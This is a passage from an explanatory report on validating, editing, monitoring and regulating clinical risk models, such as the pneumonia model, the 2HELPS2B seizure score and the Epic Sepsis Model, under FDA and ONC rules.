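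The team also edited the pneumonia model, setting the asthma term to zero and removing the drop in risk after the age of 100. The age edit affected only 28 of 5,000 patients, but the edited model wrongly predicted that two of them, who survived, would die. Those two errors lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. The 5,000 patients came from the data used to build the model, so a proper test would need different patients.

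Editing a single curve may not fully remove a pattern, because a pair term can contain it too. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which concerns ground movement in earthquakes, addresses this by rebuilding the pair terms from the corrected curves. It limits editing to variables with a strong influence and a clear physical meaning. Elevation was influential, but it may have been a proxy for soil type or distance from a river, so its curve had no obvious correct shape.

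### Choosing among equally accurate models

Reviewers may not need to edit a model if another one is just as accurate and makes more sense. FasterRisk already offers such a choice for point scores. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, extend the idea to additive models. They define the set of good models as all those with

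L(w) ≤ θ

where w is the list of heights that make up a model's curves, L is a loss that increases with bad predictions and complicated curves, and θ is the largest loss the developers will accept. There are infinitely many such models, so the method approximates the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, which a computer can search quickly.

A clinician could then ask for a model in which risk never falls with age. If the set contains one, the clinician gives up very little accuracy by choosing it. If it doesn't, the data conflict with the clinician's expectation. Similarly, if the jump at 67 or 86 appears in only some of the good models, the data can't confirm it.

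Clinicians often can't list all their requirements before they see a model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes interactive tools that let them look through the set of good models and recognise one that fits their knowledge. It reports that finding the set usually takes minutes for problems of reasonable size.

This approach works well for patterns that the data support only weakly. It is less useful for asthma, because patients with asthma did die less often. If the effect was large, every model that fits the records well will contain it in some form.

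### When data and medical belief conflict

Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma have a much higher risk if they are not in hospital. The pneumonia data could not test this medical judgement, and later studies only partly support it. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that pneumonia patients with asthma were about as likely to die as others, though they were younger. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* reports that women with chronic obstructive lung disease were less likely to die in hospital if they also had asthma, even after adjustment for other known factors.

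The type of asthma may matter. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that among patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower death rate over 28 days than those without asthma. Patients having an acute attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 12. A single yes-or-no entry for asthma would hide this difference. But all these patients were receiving hospital care, so the studies, like the pneumonia model, can't show what would happen to similar patients at home.

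Associations in a model can be misleading even when the data set is large. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model based on more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19. Some policymakers took this to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people. Smokers' risk probably looked lower because the model also included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, and so attributed part of the harm from smoking to them.

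Medical beliefs can also be wrong, like the theory that led surgeons to remove too much tissue from women with breast cancer. Whether to trust the records or the medical belief depends on the question. Past records are usually the better guide to what happens under the care those patients received. If the model will change that care, the records don't show what will happen, and a well-founded medical belief should take priority until there is better evidence. Editing a curve by hand is a rough substitute for the models that Van Geloven and colleagues recommend, which estimate the risk under each treatment option using randomised trials or methods designed to separate cause from correlation.

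Without such evidence, reviewers have to compare the harm from each possible mistake. Deleting the asthma term by mistake would lead to some unnecessary hospital stays, but keeping it by mistake could lead to deaths, which is a good reason to delete it. Clinicians should know that the resulting risk figure is a cautious default that nobody has measured.

### A procedure for the review

The doctors in the German study disagreed partly because they had no common standard. Reviewers should therefore agree beforehand on what decision the model will guide and what would justify removing a term. They can then look for common faults.

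| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious illness seems to lower the risk | Faster or more intensive treatment | What care these patients received | Delete or edit the term if the model will guide that care |
| An odd result at a value such as 0 | A code for missing or normal results | How staff recorded the value, and for how many patients | Give missing values their own category |
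| A sudden jump or drop | Too few patients | The number of patients, and whether the jump appears in other samples | Smooth the curve or choose another good model |
| Related curves that seem to contradict each other | Overlapping variables | Their combined effect | Remove one variable and refit the model |

After any edit, developers should test the model again on patients whose data they did not use to build it, and check the results separately for the patients the edit affects. If smoothing a jump makes predictions worse in a large enough group, the jump was probably real. But correcting a treatment effect should make predictions worse on past records, because those patients did receive the treatment. A loss of accuracy is therefore not a reason to restore the asthma term. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest repeating the review whenever developers refit the model to new data, perhaps every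 month.

The main weakness of any such review is that clinicians may delete a true pattern because it surprises them. They are also likely to look hardest at the curves that seem wrong, so they may miss a false pattern that matches their beliefs. One data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted. Another thought it more objective to refit the model until it showed the expected trends, but this can hide a true surprise just as well, and it may leave no record of what changed.

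A reviewer who believes that ageing is gradual might smooth out the jump at 67, for example, and lose a sign that retirement affects how soon people seek care. If the developers keep the original curve, they can use data from later patients to check whether the reviewer was right. They can't do this for asthma as long as hospitals keep admitting patients who have it, because nobody will see what would have happened to those patients at home.

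## Testing the model on new patients and watching it in use

A clinician can agree with every item in a point score and still get a wrong risk from its table. As with SAPS II, the error shows only in the outcomes of many patients. External validation tests a finished model on patients from places or times other than those its developers used. A hospital that adopts the model has to keep checking it, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

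### The seizure score at six centres

The developers of 2HELPS2B first tested it only on the database they had used to build it. In a 2017 editorial that The Hospitalist summarises, the neurologists Czeisler and Claassen pointed out that nobody had validated the score on EEG recordings shorter than six hours. They also thought it unclear how much risk doctors should accept when they stop monitoring, and asked for prospective studies, which enrol patients first and then wait for the outcomes.

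The main external validation, published in 2020, used existing records instead. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues applied the score to 2,111 adults who had at least 12 hours of EEG at five American centres and one in Brussels. The researchers aimed for an average calibration error below 5% and got 4.0%, compared with 2.7% in the development data. The AUC was 0.804, down from 0.819. Chance could explain both differences, but the confidence interval for the calibration error ran from 2.8% to 6.2%, so the true error could be above 5%.

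| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | Under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Observed, development data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Observed, six centres | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The error for patients who scored two points appeared again, with the same observed risk of 34%. Two separate groups of patients are unlikely to show the same error by chance, so the fault is probably in the formula. A hospital would do better to tell its doctors that about a third of these patients have a seizure.

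The external test was not independent, because several of the researchers who ran it had developed the score and all six centres belonged to the research consortium that had supplied the original data. Almost half the patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital. Struck and colleagues consider selection the largest potential limitation, because the study included only patients whom doctors had already chosen to monitor. If a hospital starts screening more widely, its patients may have a lower risk at each score.

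*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 2HELPS2B on a different kind of recording: 670 routine EEGs, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. The Taiwanese team had no part in developing the score. Among recordings with a score of 1, 12% were followed by a seizure within a day, exactly the published risk. The match may be partly luck, because the team counted only clinical seizures, while 2HELPS2B also predicts those without visible signs.

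### What one hour of EEG can show

In the main test, Struck and colleagues calculated the score from the whole recording, so a finding could have appeared after the seizure it was supposed to predict. Doctors need the score early, while they can still decide how long to monitor. The researchers recalculated it from the first hour alone. They left out patients who had a seizure in that hour, because those patients clearly needed more monitoring. The average calibration error was 4.2%, almost the same as before.

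| Score after one hour | Patients | Had a later seizure | Recommended monitoring | Chance of missing a seizure by stopping then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

The recommended monitoring times are based on data from the two hospitals that recorded when each patient's first seizure began. The researchers estimated how the remaining risk of a seizure falls with each seizure-free hour, and recommended monitoring until it drops below 5%. Doctors who want it below 2% would need to monitor for about 3, 29 or 30 hours, depending on the patient's score. The risk estimate for the highest scores is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 8.6%, and none of the estimates extends beyond 72 hours.

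The three groups contain only 1,501 of the 2,111 patients. Seizures in the first hour can explain at most about 300 of the 610 missing patients, and the paper does not account for the rest.

### Whether the score improves decisions

A hospital could simply monitor everyone, so a score is useful only if it leads to better decisions than that. Net benefit is a way to compare the two policies:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

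Here N is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of monitored patients who have a seizure, and FP (false positives) is the number of monitored patients who do not. The decision threshold is t, and t / (1 − t) is the weight given to each false positive. At a threshold of 5% the weight is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, so the doctor would accept 19 unnecessary recordings to find one patient with seizures.

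Struck and colleagues do not report net benefit, but their one-hour groups provide the numbers for it. About 18 patients in the lowest group had a seizure, 72 in the middle group and 82 in the highest. If doctors monitor the two higher groups, they monitor 907 patients, of whom about 154 have a seizure and 753 do not:

(154 − 753 / 19) / 1,501 = 0.076

If they monitor everyone, they include all the patients with seizures, but also everyone without. The group percentages put these at about 172.5 and 1,328.5 patients:

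(172.5 − 1,328.5 / 19) / 1,501 = 0.068

Monitoring nobody has a net benefit of zero. The score's advantage of 0.008 is equivalent to finding eight more patients with seizures per 1,000 without any extra monitoring, or to making about 150 fewer unnecessary recordings per 1,000 patients without missing any more seizures.

The best policy depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Monitor everyone | Monitor scores of 1 or more | Monitor scores of 2 or more |
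|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| 5% | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| 15% | −0.041 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

A doctor who would monitor any patient with a risk of 2% or more should ignore the score and monitor everyone, because even the lowest-risk group has a risk of 3.1%. A hospital with few machines might have to use a threshold of 15%, and should then monitor only the highest-risk group. A graph of net benefit across many thresholds is called a decision curve.

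This calculation treats 12 hours of monitoring as the same burden as three days. It also assumes that finding a seizure helps the patient and that doctors monitor long enough to catch every seizure. If they stopped at the recommended times, they would miss about 34 of the 154 patients with seizures in the two higher groups, and the net benefit would fall to about 0.053. That figure can't fairly be compared with 0.068, which assumes up to three days of monitoring for everyone. A fuller comparison would have to account for the burden of each hour.

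### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals can test an opaque model in the same way, and tests of the Epic Sepsis Model show why they should. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted version 1 while its formula was secret and there was little independent evidence about it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation based on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

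University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives one reason for the gap. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the official definitions and left out predictions made after a clinician had acted.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

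In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found that version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems, where version 1 had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. But the score at which version 2 caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's alert level. Epic advises against using the model in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis before they had a usable prediction. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

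Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, tested version 2 silently, without showing its predictions to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions for 198,494 hospital visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the one researchers use most and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The predictions were the same each time, so an AUC for sepsis means little without the definition used.

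Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. They kept only the predictions made before anyone ordered a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues did a similar check that also covered orders for antibiotics and cultures, and found falls of only 0.01 to 0.03. The model can therefore give doctors some early warning, but how much seems to depend on the hospital and the method of checking.

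The model's scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities, the average calibration error was 5 percentage points, which is larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis (2.9%).

### Checking groups of patients separately

A model can be well calibrated overall even if its risks are too high for some patients and too low for others, because the errors can cancel out. Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, checked for this in 1,528 patients with four kinds of brain injury.

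| Injury | Seizures at score 0 | Seizures at score 1 | Seizures at score 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm | 2.5% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| Bleeding within the brain | 3.3% | 17.6% | 38.5% |
| Bleeding under the brain's outer lining | 2.0% | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| Injury from a blow to the head | 3.4% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

A score of 0 meant a low risk for every type of injury, which supports using it to identify patients who can do without long monitoring. At higher scores, the risk differed greatly between types of injury. The last column combines scores from 2 to 7, so part of its spread may arise because some injuries produce more of the highest scores. But even at a score of 1, the risks range from 6.3% to 17.6%. These patients had no history of epilepsy and came from the same expanding database as the original score, so this was a subgroup check, not an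 external validation.

Including many easy cases in a test can also make a model look better than it is for the patients who matter most. In the Boston study, 68% of the visits were to emergency departments and ended without admission, and most of these patients were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

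Neither sepsis study found a large disadvantage for any racial or ethnic group. But both relied mainly on the AUC, which would not reveal whether predicted risks were consistently too low for one group. Hospitals should also compare predicted and observed risks in each group.

### What happened when hospitals adopted 2HELPS2B

The first reports were very favourable. *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke University press release by Kingery, describes a year of use at the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital. Monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%, which let the hospitals monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. The release does not explain how the fall was measured or which patients were compared, and despite its title it gives no figures on deaths. The threefold increase could have been calculated from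 the fall in monitoring time rather than observed, since machines that spend 36.4% as long on each patient can serve 2.7 times as many.

Later studies provide more detail and show smaller effects. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025, *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*) added a template to EEG reports at the University of Texas Medical Branch in January 2025. The template gave the patient's score, seizure risk and recommended length of monitoring. The team reported 22.5% less monitoring in low-risk patients over the next four months than in the two months before, short of their 30% goal.

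| Score | Average before | Average after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

The 22.5% figure somewhat overstates the drop. It matches the change from December, the higher of the two earlier months, to February, the lowest of the four later ones. Comparing patients with the same scores gives a drop of about 20%. Doctors only partly followed the advice, since patients with a score of 0 still had 16 times the recommended monitoring. Some of the longest recordings were for patients whose hearts had stopped, and doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge their chances of recovery.

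None of the 101 low-risk patients had a recorded seizure. The researchers had removed everyone with a seizure before comparing the hours, but they report that all 18 adults removed for this reason had scored above 2, so the exclusions don't explain the absence of recorded seizures at lower scores. With 101 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and seizures without outward signs would have been missed once the EEG was off.

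Valaparla and colleagues counted a score of 2 as low risk, though the validation study had classed it as high. At the published risks, about 17 of their 101 low-risk patients should have had seizures, but none did. All 18 patients with seizures were in the neurocritical care unit, while few of the patients without seizures were, so the published risks may be too high for patients elsewhere in the hospital.

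The University of North Carolina introduced the score through a daily conversation between the intensive care doctor and the EEG reader. In *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, an interim report on 235 patients, Whalen, Aseem and colleagues (2022) found less monitoring at all levels of risk. Doctors also detected markedly fewer seizures in the high-risk group, though there were too few patients to tell whether shorter monitoring was the cause. In *Implementation of 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score*, Fink and Asim reported that by 2023 the project had 437 patients and no significant difference in seizure detection. They had not yet checked how often doctors had to restart an EEG after stopping it too early.

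The finished study appeared in 2025. Clio Rubinos, who oversaw the study, said in a 2025 VJNeurology interview, *The 2HELPS2B score*, that monitoring had fallen only for patients with a score of 0 and that seizure detection had not changed significantly. The reduction at a score of 0 is the only one that appears in all three accounts.

All of these studies compare patients before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the results. In Texas, the researchers also gave talks and sent reminders. In North Carolina, the daily conversation might have shortened monitoring even without a score. Both teams also had to calculate the earlier patients' scores from old records. A stronger design would introduce the score in different units at different times, in random order, and compare units with and without it during the same months. It is still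 plausible that the score reduces monitoring, because doctors who follow it will monitor less. It is much less certain that it does so without missing seizures, because there were few seizures in the studies.

### Drift and recalibration

A model drifts when it loses accuracy over time because patients, treatments or ways of recording findings change. SAPS II drifted as intensive care improved. 2HELPS2B could drift if EEG readers began to use a broader definition of brief rhythmic discharges. More patients would then get two points for these discharges, and the average risk at a given score would probably fall.

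Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model for drift by calculating its performance every week for more than five months, and found none. But their weekly measures, the AUC and a related one, mainly show how well a model ranks patients, so they could miss predicted risks that had become too high, as SAPS II's did.

Tracking calibration takes many patients. If the true risk at a score of 1 rose from 12% to 15%, a hospital would need about 1,000 patients with that score to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Texas hospitals had 47 such patients in four months, so they would need about seven years. Small hospitals can get an answer sooner by pooling their results.

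Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks without changing how it ranks patients. The simplest method adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. At the six centres, observed risks were higher than predicted at every score except 0. Adding 0.25 to the log-odds brings most of the predictions closer to the observed risks.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
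| After adding 0.25 | 6% | 15% | 32% | 56% |
| Observed | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% |

The correction makes the estimate for a score of 0 less accurate and raises it above the 5% threshold. A doctor who followed the corrected estimate would go back to monitoring everyone. For a short score with enough patients at each total, it is safer to replace the predicted risks with the observed ones. Because 2HELPS2B is transparent, a hospital can print the new table and any doctor can see what changed. With a proprietary model, the hospital may be able to adjust the output but not find out which part of the model caused the error.

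### Predictions that change the care they predict

Once doctors act on a model, its predictions affect the outcomes that the hospital would use to check it. In an invented example, 100 patients have a score of 3 and a 50% risk of seizures. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 30% with a drug that halves the risk, so 25 of these patients have seizures. An analyst compares this with the 50 seizures the model predicted and recalibrates it, lowering the risk for this score to 25%. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating patients with this score, and 50 of the next 100 have seizures. The recalibration was dangerous because the original estimate was correct for untreated patients.

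Low scores have the opposite problem. If doctors stop the EEG after an hour for everyone with a score of 0, they will miss most of the later seizures in this group, and the records will seem to confirm that the risk is close to zero. A hospital could guard against this by monitoring a random sample of these patients for longer.

Acting on a prediction can also help make it true, as in the hypothetical hospital that withheld radiotherapy from patients with short predicted survival. A sepsis alert can change whether a patient is recorded as having sepsis, even if the patient's condition stays the same. The research definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, a patient who already has a failing organ then meets the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have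 inflated the accuracy they measured. They think a large effect is unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed the same after version 2 arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

The Boston team avoided the problem by hiding the predictions, but a silent test is easiest before a hospital adopts a model. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. After adoption, the clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that compares patients whose doctors see the predictions with patients whose doctors do not. The trial measures patients' outcomes, so it doesn't matter that the model changes their care.

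Few AI products have evidence of this kind. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or return to hospital. The search may have missed some studies, and many of the devices are not risk models. Simple scores can also lack evidence about these outcomes. The Texas and North Carolina teams measured hours of EEG and numbers of seizures, which cannot show whether patients recovered better because their doctors used 2HELPS2B.

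## Documenting the model so that its basis can be reviewed

A doctor cannot learn from the six items of 2HELPS2B that its developers left out patients admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring, or that the predicted risk for a score of 2 is too low. Someone has to write these facts down where the doctor will find them.

In American law, this documentation also helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. Software can fall outside the definition if its maker intends clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations and use their own judgement. If clinicians are meant to rely mainly on the software, the FDA can regulate it as a device, which may mean reviewing it before it goes on sale.

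### The four criteria

Congress created this exemption in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate. To stay outside the definition of a device, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
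2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. A radiologist's written findings are medical information, while the scan itself is an image. Among borderline cases, the FDA counts five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from separate visits.

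Under the third criterion, software may offer a doctor a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device.

### What the clinician needs to know

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends four kinds of information. Here is what each might contain for 2HELPS2B.

| Information | Possible entry for 2HELPS2B |
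|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patients | Helps doctors decide how long to continue an EEG in hospital patients; not for planned epilepsy admissions |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Five EEG findings named by a trained reader, and any earlier seizure |
| Plain description of the method, data and validation | A computer search chose the points, using recordings from three hospitals; in a later test at six centres, 34% of patients with a score of 2 had a seizure, not 27% |
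| What is known and unknown about this patient | The EEG has run for 40 minutes; nobody has been able to obtain the patient's history |

The first three entries are the same for everyone, but the last one depends on the patient. If a patient has one point from the EEG and an unknown history, the score could be 1, with a risk of 12%, or 2, with a risk of 27%. Software that treats the missing history as "no earlier seizure" would show only the 12% risk.

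The FDA describes a product that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram but is inadequately documented. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The label states its purpose, intended users and patients, and doctors have time to review its advice. The product still counts as a device because the maker does not properly disclose which facts it takes from the patient's record. Doctors also can't find out whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

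In a more successful example, software uses age and daily step counts to suggest follow-up for people with chronic lung disease. It shows the patient's steps beside those of similar patients and points out missing days or large swings that could affect the advice. The FDA also wants makers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, to avoid overloading clinicians.

### Why a 24-hour prediction is a device

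A risk estimate does not fit the third criterion well, because it is a single output and not a list of options. For some single-output tools, the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the agency could change its policy without a change in the law.

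The FDA pairs its examples with similar products that it would regulate.

| Enforcement discretion | Device that the FDA would regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or also uses genetic variants of no established relevance |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan care | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
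| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

In three of these pairs, the main difference is time. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alert prompted them.

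The FDA's reasoning is sound for a long or opaque model, but how soon an event may happen is different from how long the clinician has to decide. A clinician can check a six-item score in a minute, even if it predicts an event within a day. The FDA makes no exception for models that clinicians can review quickly, so the same limit applies to a short point score and a large neural network.

The guidance also does not define "time-critical". One of its examples of time-critical software uses daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure to predict hospital admission for heart failure, but the example does not specify how far ahead. Another is a sepsis alarm, which seems to fit the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model.

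The earlier September 2022 version of the guidance was stricter about risk estimates. Software that gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease failed the third criterion, so the cardiovascular tool in the table would have been a device. Time-critical software failed the same criterion. The FDA now discusses time mainly under the fourth criterion, as part of whether the clinician can review the recommendation. It still cites both criteria in some of its examples of urgent software, and those products remain devices.

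### A reviewable basis without a transparent model

The FDA asks makers for a plain-language account of the software's basis, even if the software is complex or proprietary, but does not require them to publish a formula. The method described can be machine learning. An opaque model could therefore meet the fourth criterion if its maker documented the data and tests well and showed which variables mattered for each patient.

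The FDA has good reasons not to limit its exemption to transparent models. A public formula can still give outdated risks, as SAPS II shows, so a doctor may learn more from a description of the patients used to develop the model and a recent validation. With such a limit, makers of more accurate opaque models would have to go through device regulation, and some might give up. The present approach also lets companies keep their formulas secret, which may encourage them to invest.

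However, a clinician could read all this documentation and still be unable to check the estimate for a particular patient. A list of key variables does not show whether an opaque model already accounts for something the clinician has just learned from the family. The list is also a post hoc explanation, and the guidance sets no standard for how closely it must match the model's calculation.

The fourth criterion also depends on what the maker intends, so software can meet it even if few clinicians review the software's basis. The FDA notes only that some developers may need to test whether users can review it. If software is not a device, the agency does not review its documentation before sale.

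The FDA's list is a sensible minimum for any risk model, but it does not ensure clinicians can tell when to depart from an estimate. Where clinicians often have information that the model does not use, it would be reasonable to ask makers to show how much each input added to the estimated risk and to say when those figures are approximate.

### Applying the criteria to 2HELPS2B

One program that calculates 2HELPS2B might rely on a trained reader to examine the EEG and enter the findings, while another might detect the patterns in the waveform itself. The guidance contains no EEG example, so the answers below rely on similar cases.

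| Criterion | Reader enters the findings | Software reads the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably met | Not met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Probably met | Not met |
| 3. Supports a decision without directing it | Uncertain, because the output is a single risk | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| 4. Reviewable basis | Uncertain, because the decision may be time-critical | Uncertain, and harder to meet if the doctor cannot check the findings |
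| Likely result | Unclear; enforcement discretion is possible | Device |

The second program is easier to classify. The FDA treats software as a device if it analyses the waveform of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An EEG waveform is the same kind of input, so the second program would also be a device, even though its final step is a sum anyone can do.

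The FDA accepts an ECG report as medical information when a clinician has described an abnormal rhythm in it, so the EEG reader's findings in the first program should qualify too. The time frame is harder to judge, because Ustun and Rudin describe the score as predicting a seizure within 24 hours, the same period that makes the cardiovascular tool a device. But doctors mainly use the score to decide whether to continue an EEG for another few hours or days, which leaves time to check six items. If they used it to decide whether to give a drug immediately, the program would probably be a device.

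The program's output could also matter. The FDA would regulate software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and identifies whether to start a particular drug. The inputs are acceptable, but the output is a specific instruction for an urgent decision. A calculator that shows only the seizure risk is therefore less likely to be regulated than one that also specifies 12 hours of monitoring.

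A hospital might also use an authorised program to identify the EEG patterns and a separate calculator to add the points. The program would be a device, but the calculator might not be, because the FDA accepts summaries of the output of some legally marketed image-analysis software as medical information. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat EEG findings the same way.

### Reporting the study behind the model

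A clinician who wants more detail than a label provides can read the published study, if it reports enough. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It replaced a 2015 checklist and covers both regression and machine learning.

TRIPOD+AI goes further than the FDA on the formula, asking researchers to give enough detail for others to calculate the risk for new patients and to state any restrictions on access. It also asks them to define the outcome and the period the prediction covers, explain how they handled missing data, and account for the participants at each stage. They should also explain what users should do when an input is missing or of poor quality.

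The 2017 study of 2HELPS2B came out long before this checklist and would meet some items better than others. It reports all the points and risks, so anyone can calculate the score. But its prediction has no fixed period, and its counts of recordings do not match. The checklist would have prompted the researchers to address both problems. However, the checklist does not measure a model's quality, so a complete report can still describe a poor model.

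### The American disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, whether or not it counts as a medical device. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the facts include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

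Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed them in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The evidence on use came at least partly from developers, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes, and developers bore the cost of complying.

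The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. A letter published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2026) opposed removing them without an alternative. Other critics said the disclosures were mainly read by the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software. This objection is strong, because a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert can use 31 facts about it, even though a doctor on a night shift has little use for them.

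Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so, to ask again after every update, and to record how often staff override the software. Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance shows why such records are useful. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised that to 84%.

Large hospitals will probably negotiate such terms more easily than small ones. They are unlikely to get lower prices in return, because ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether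 that will include new disclosure requirements.

### The EU AI Act

In the United States, letting clinicians review the basis for a model's recommendations can help keep the software outside device regulation. The EU AI Act instead requires documentation and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

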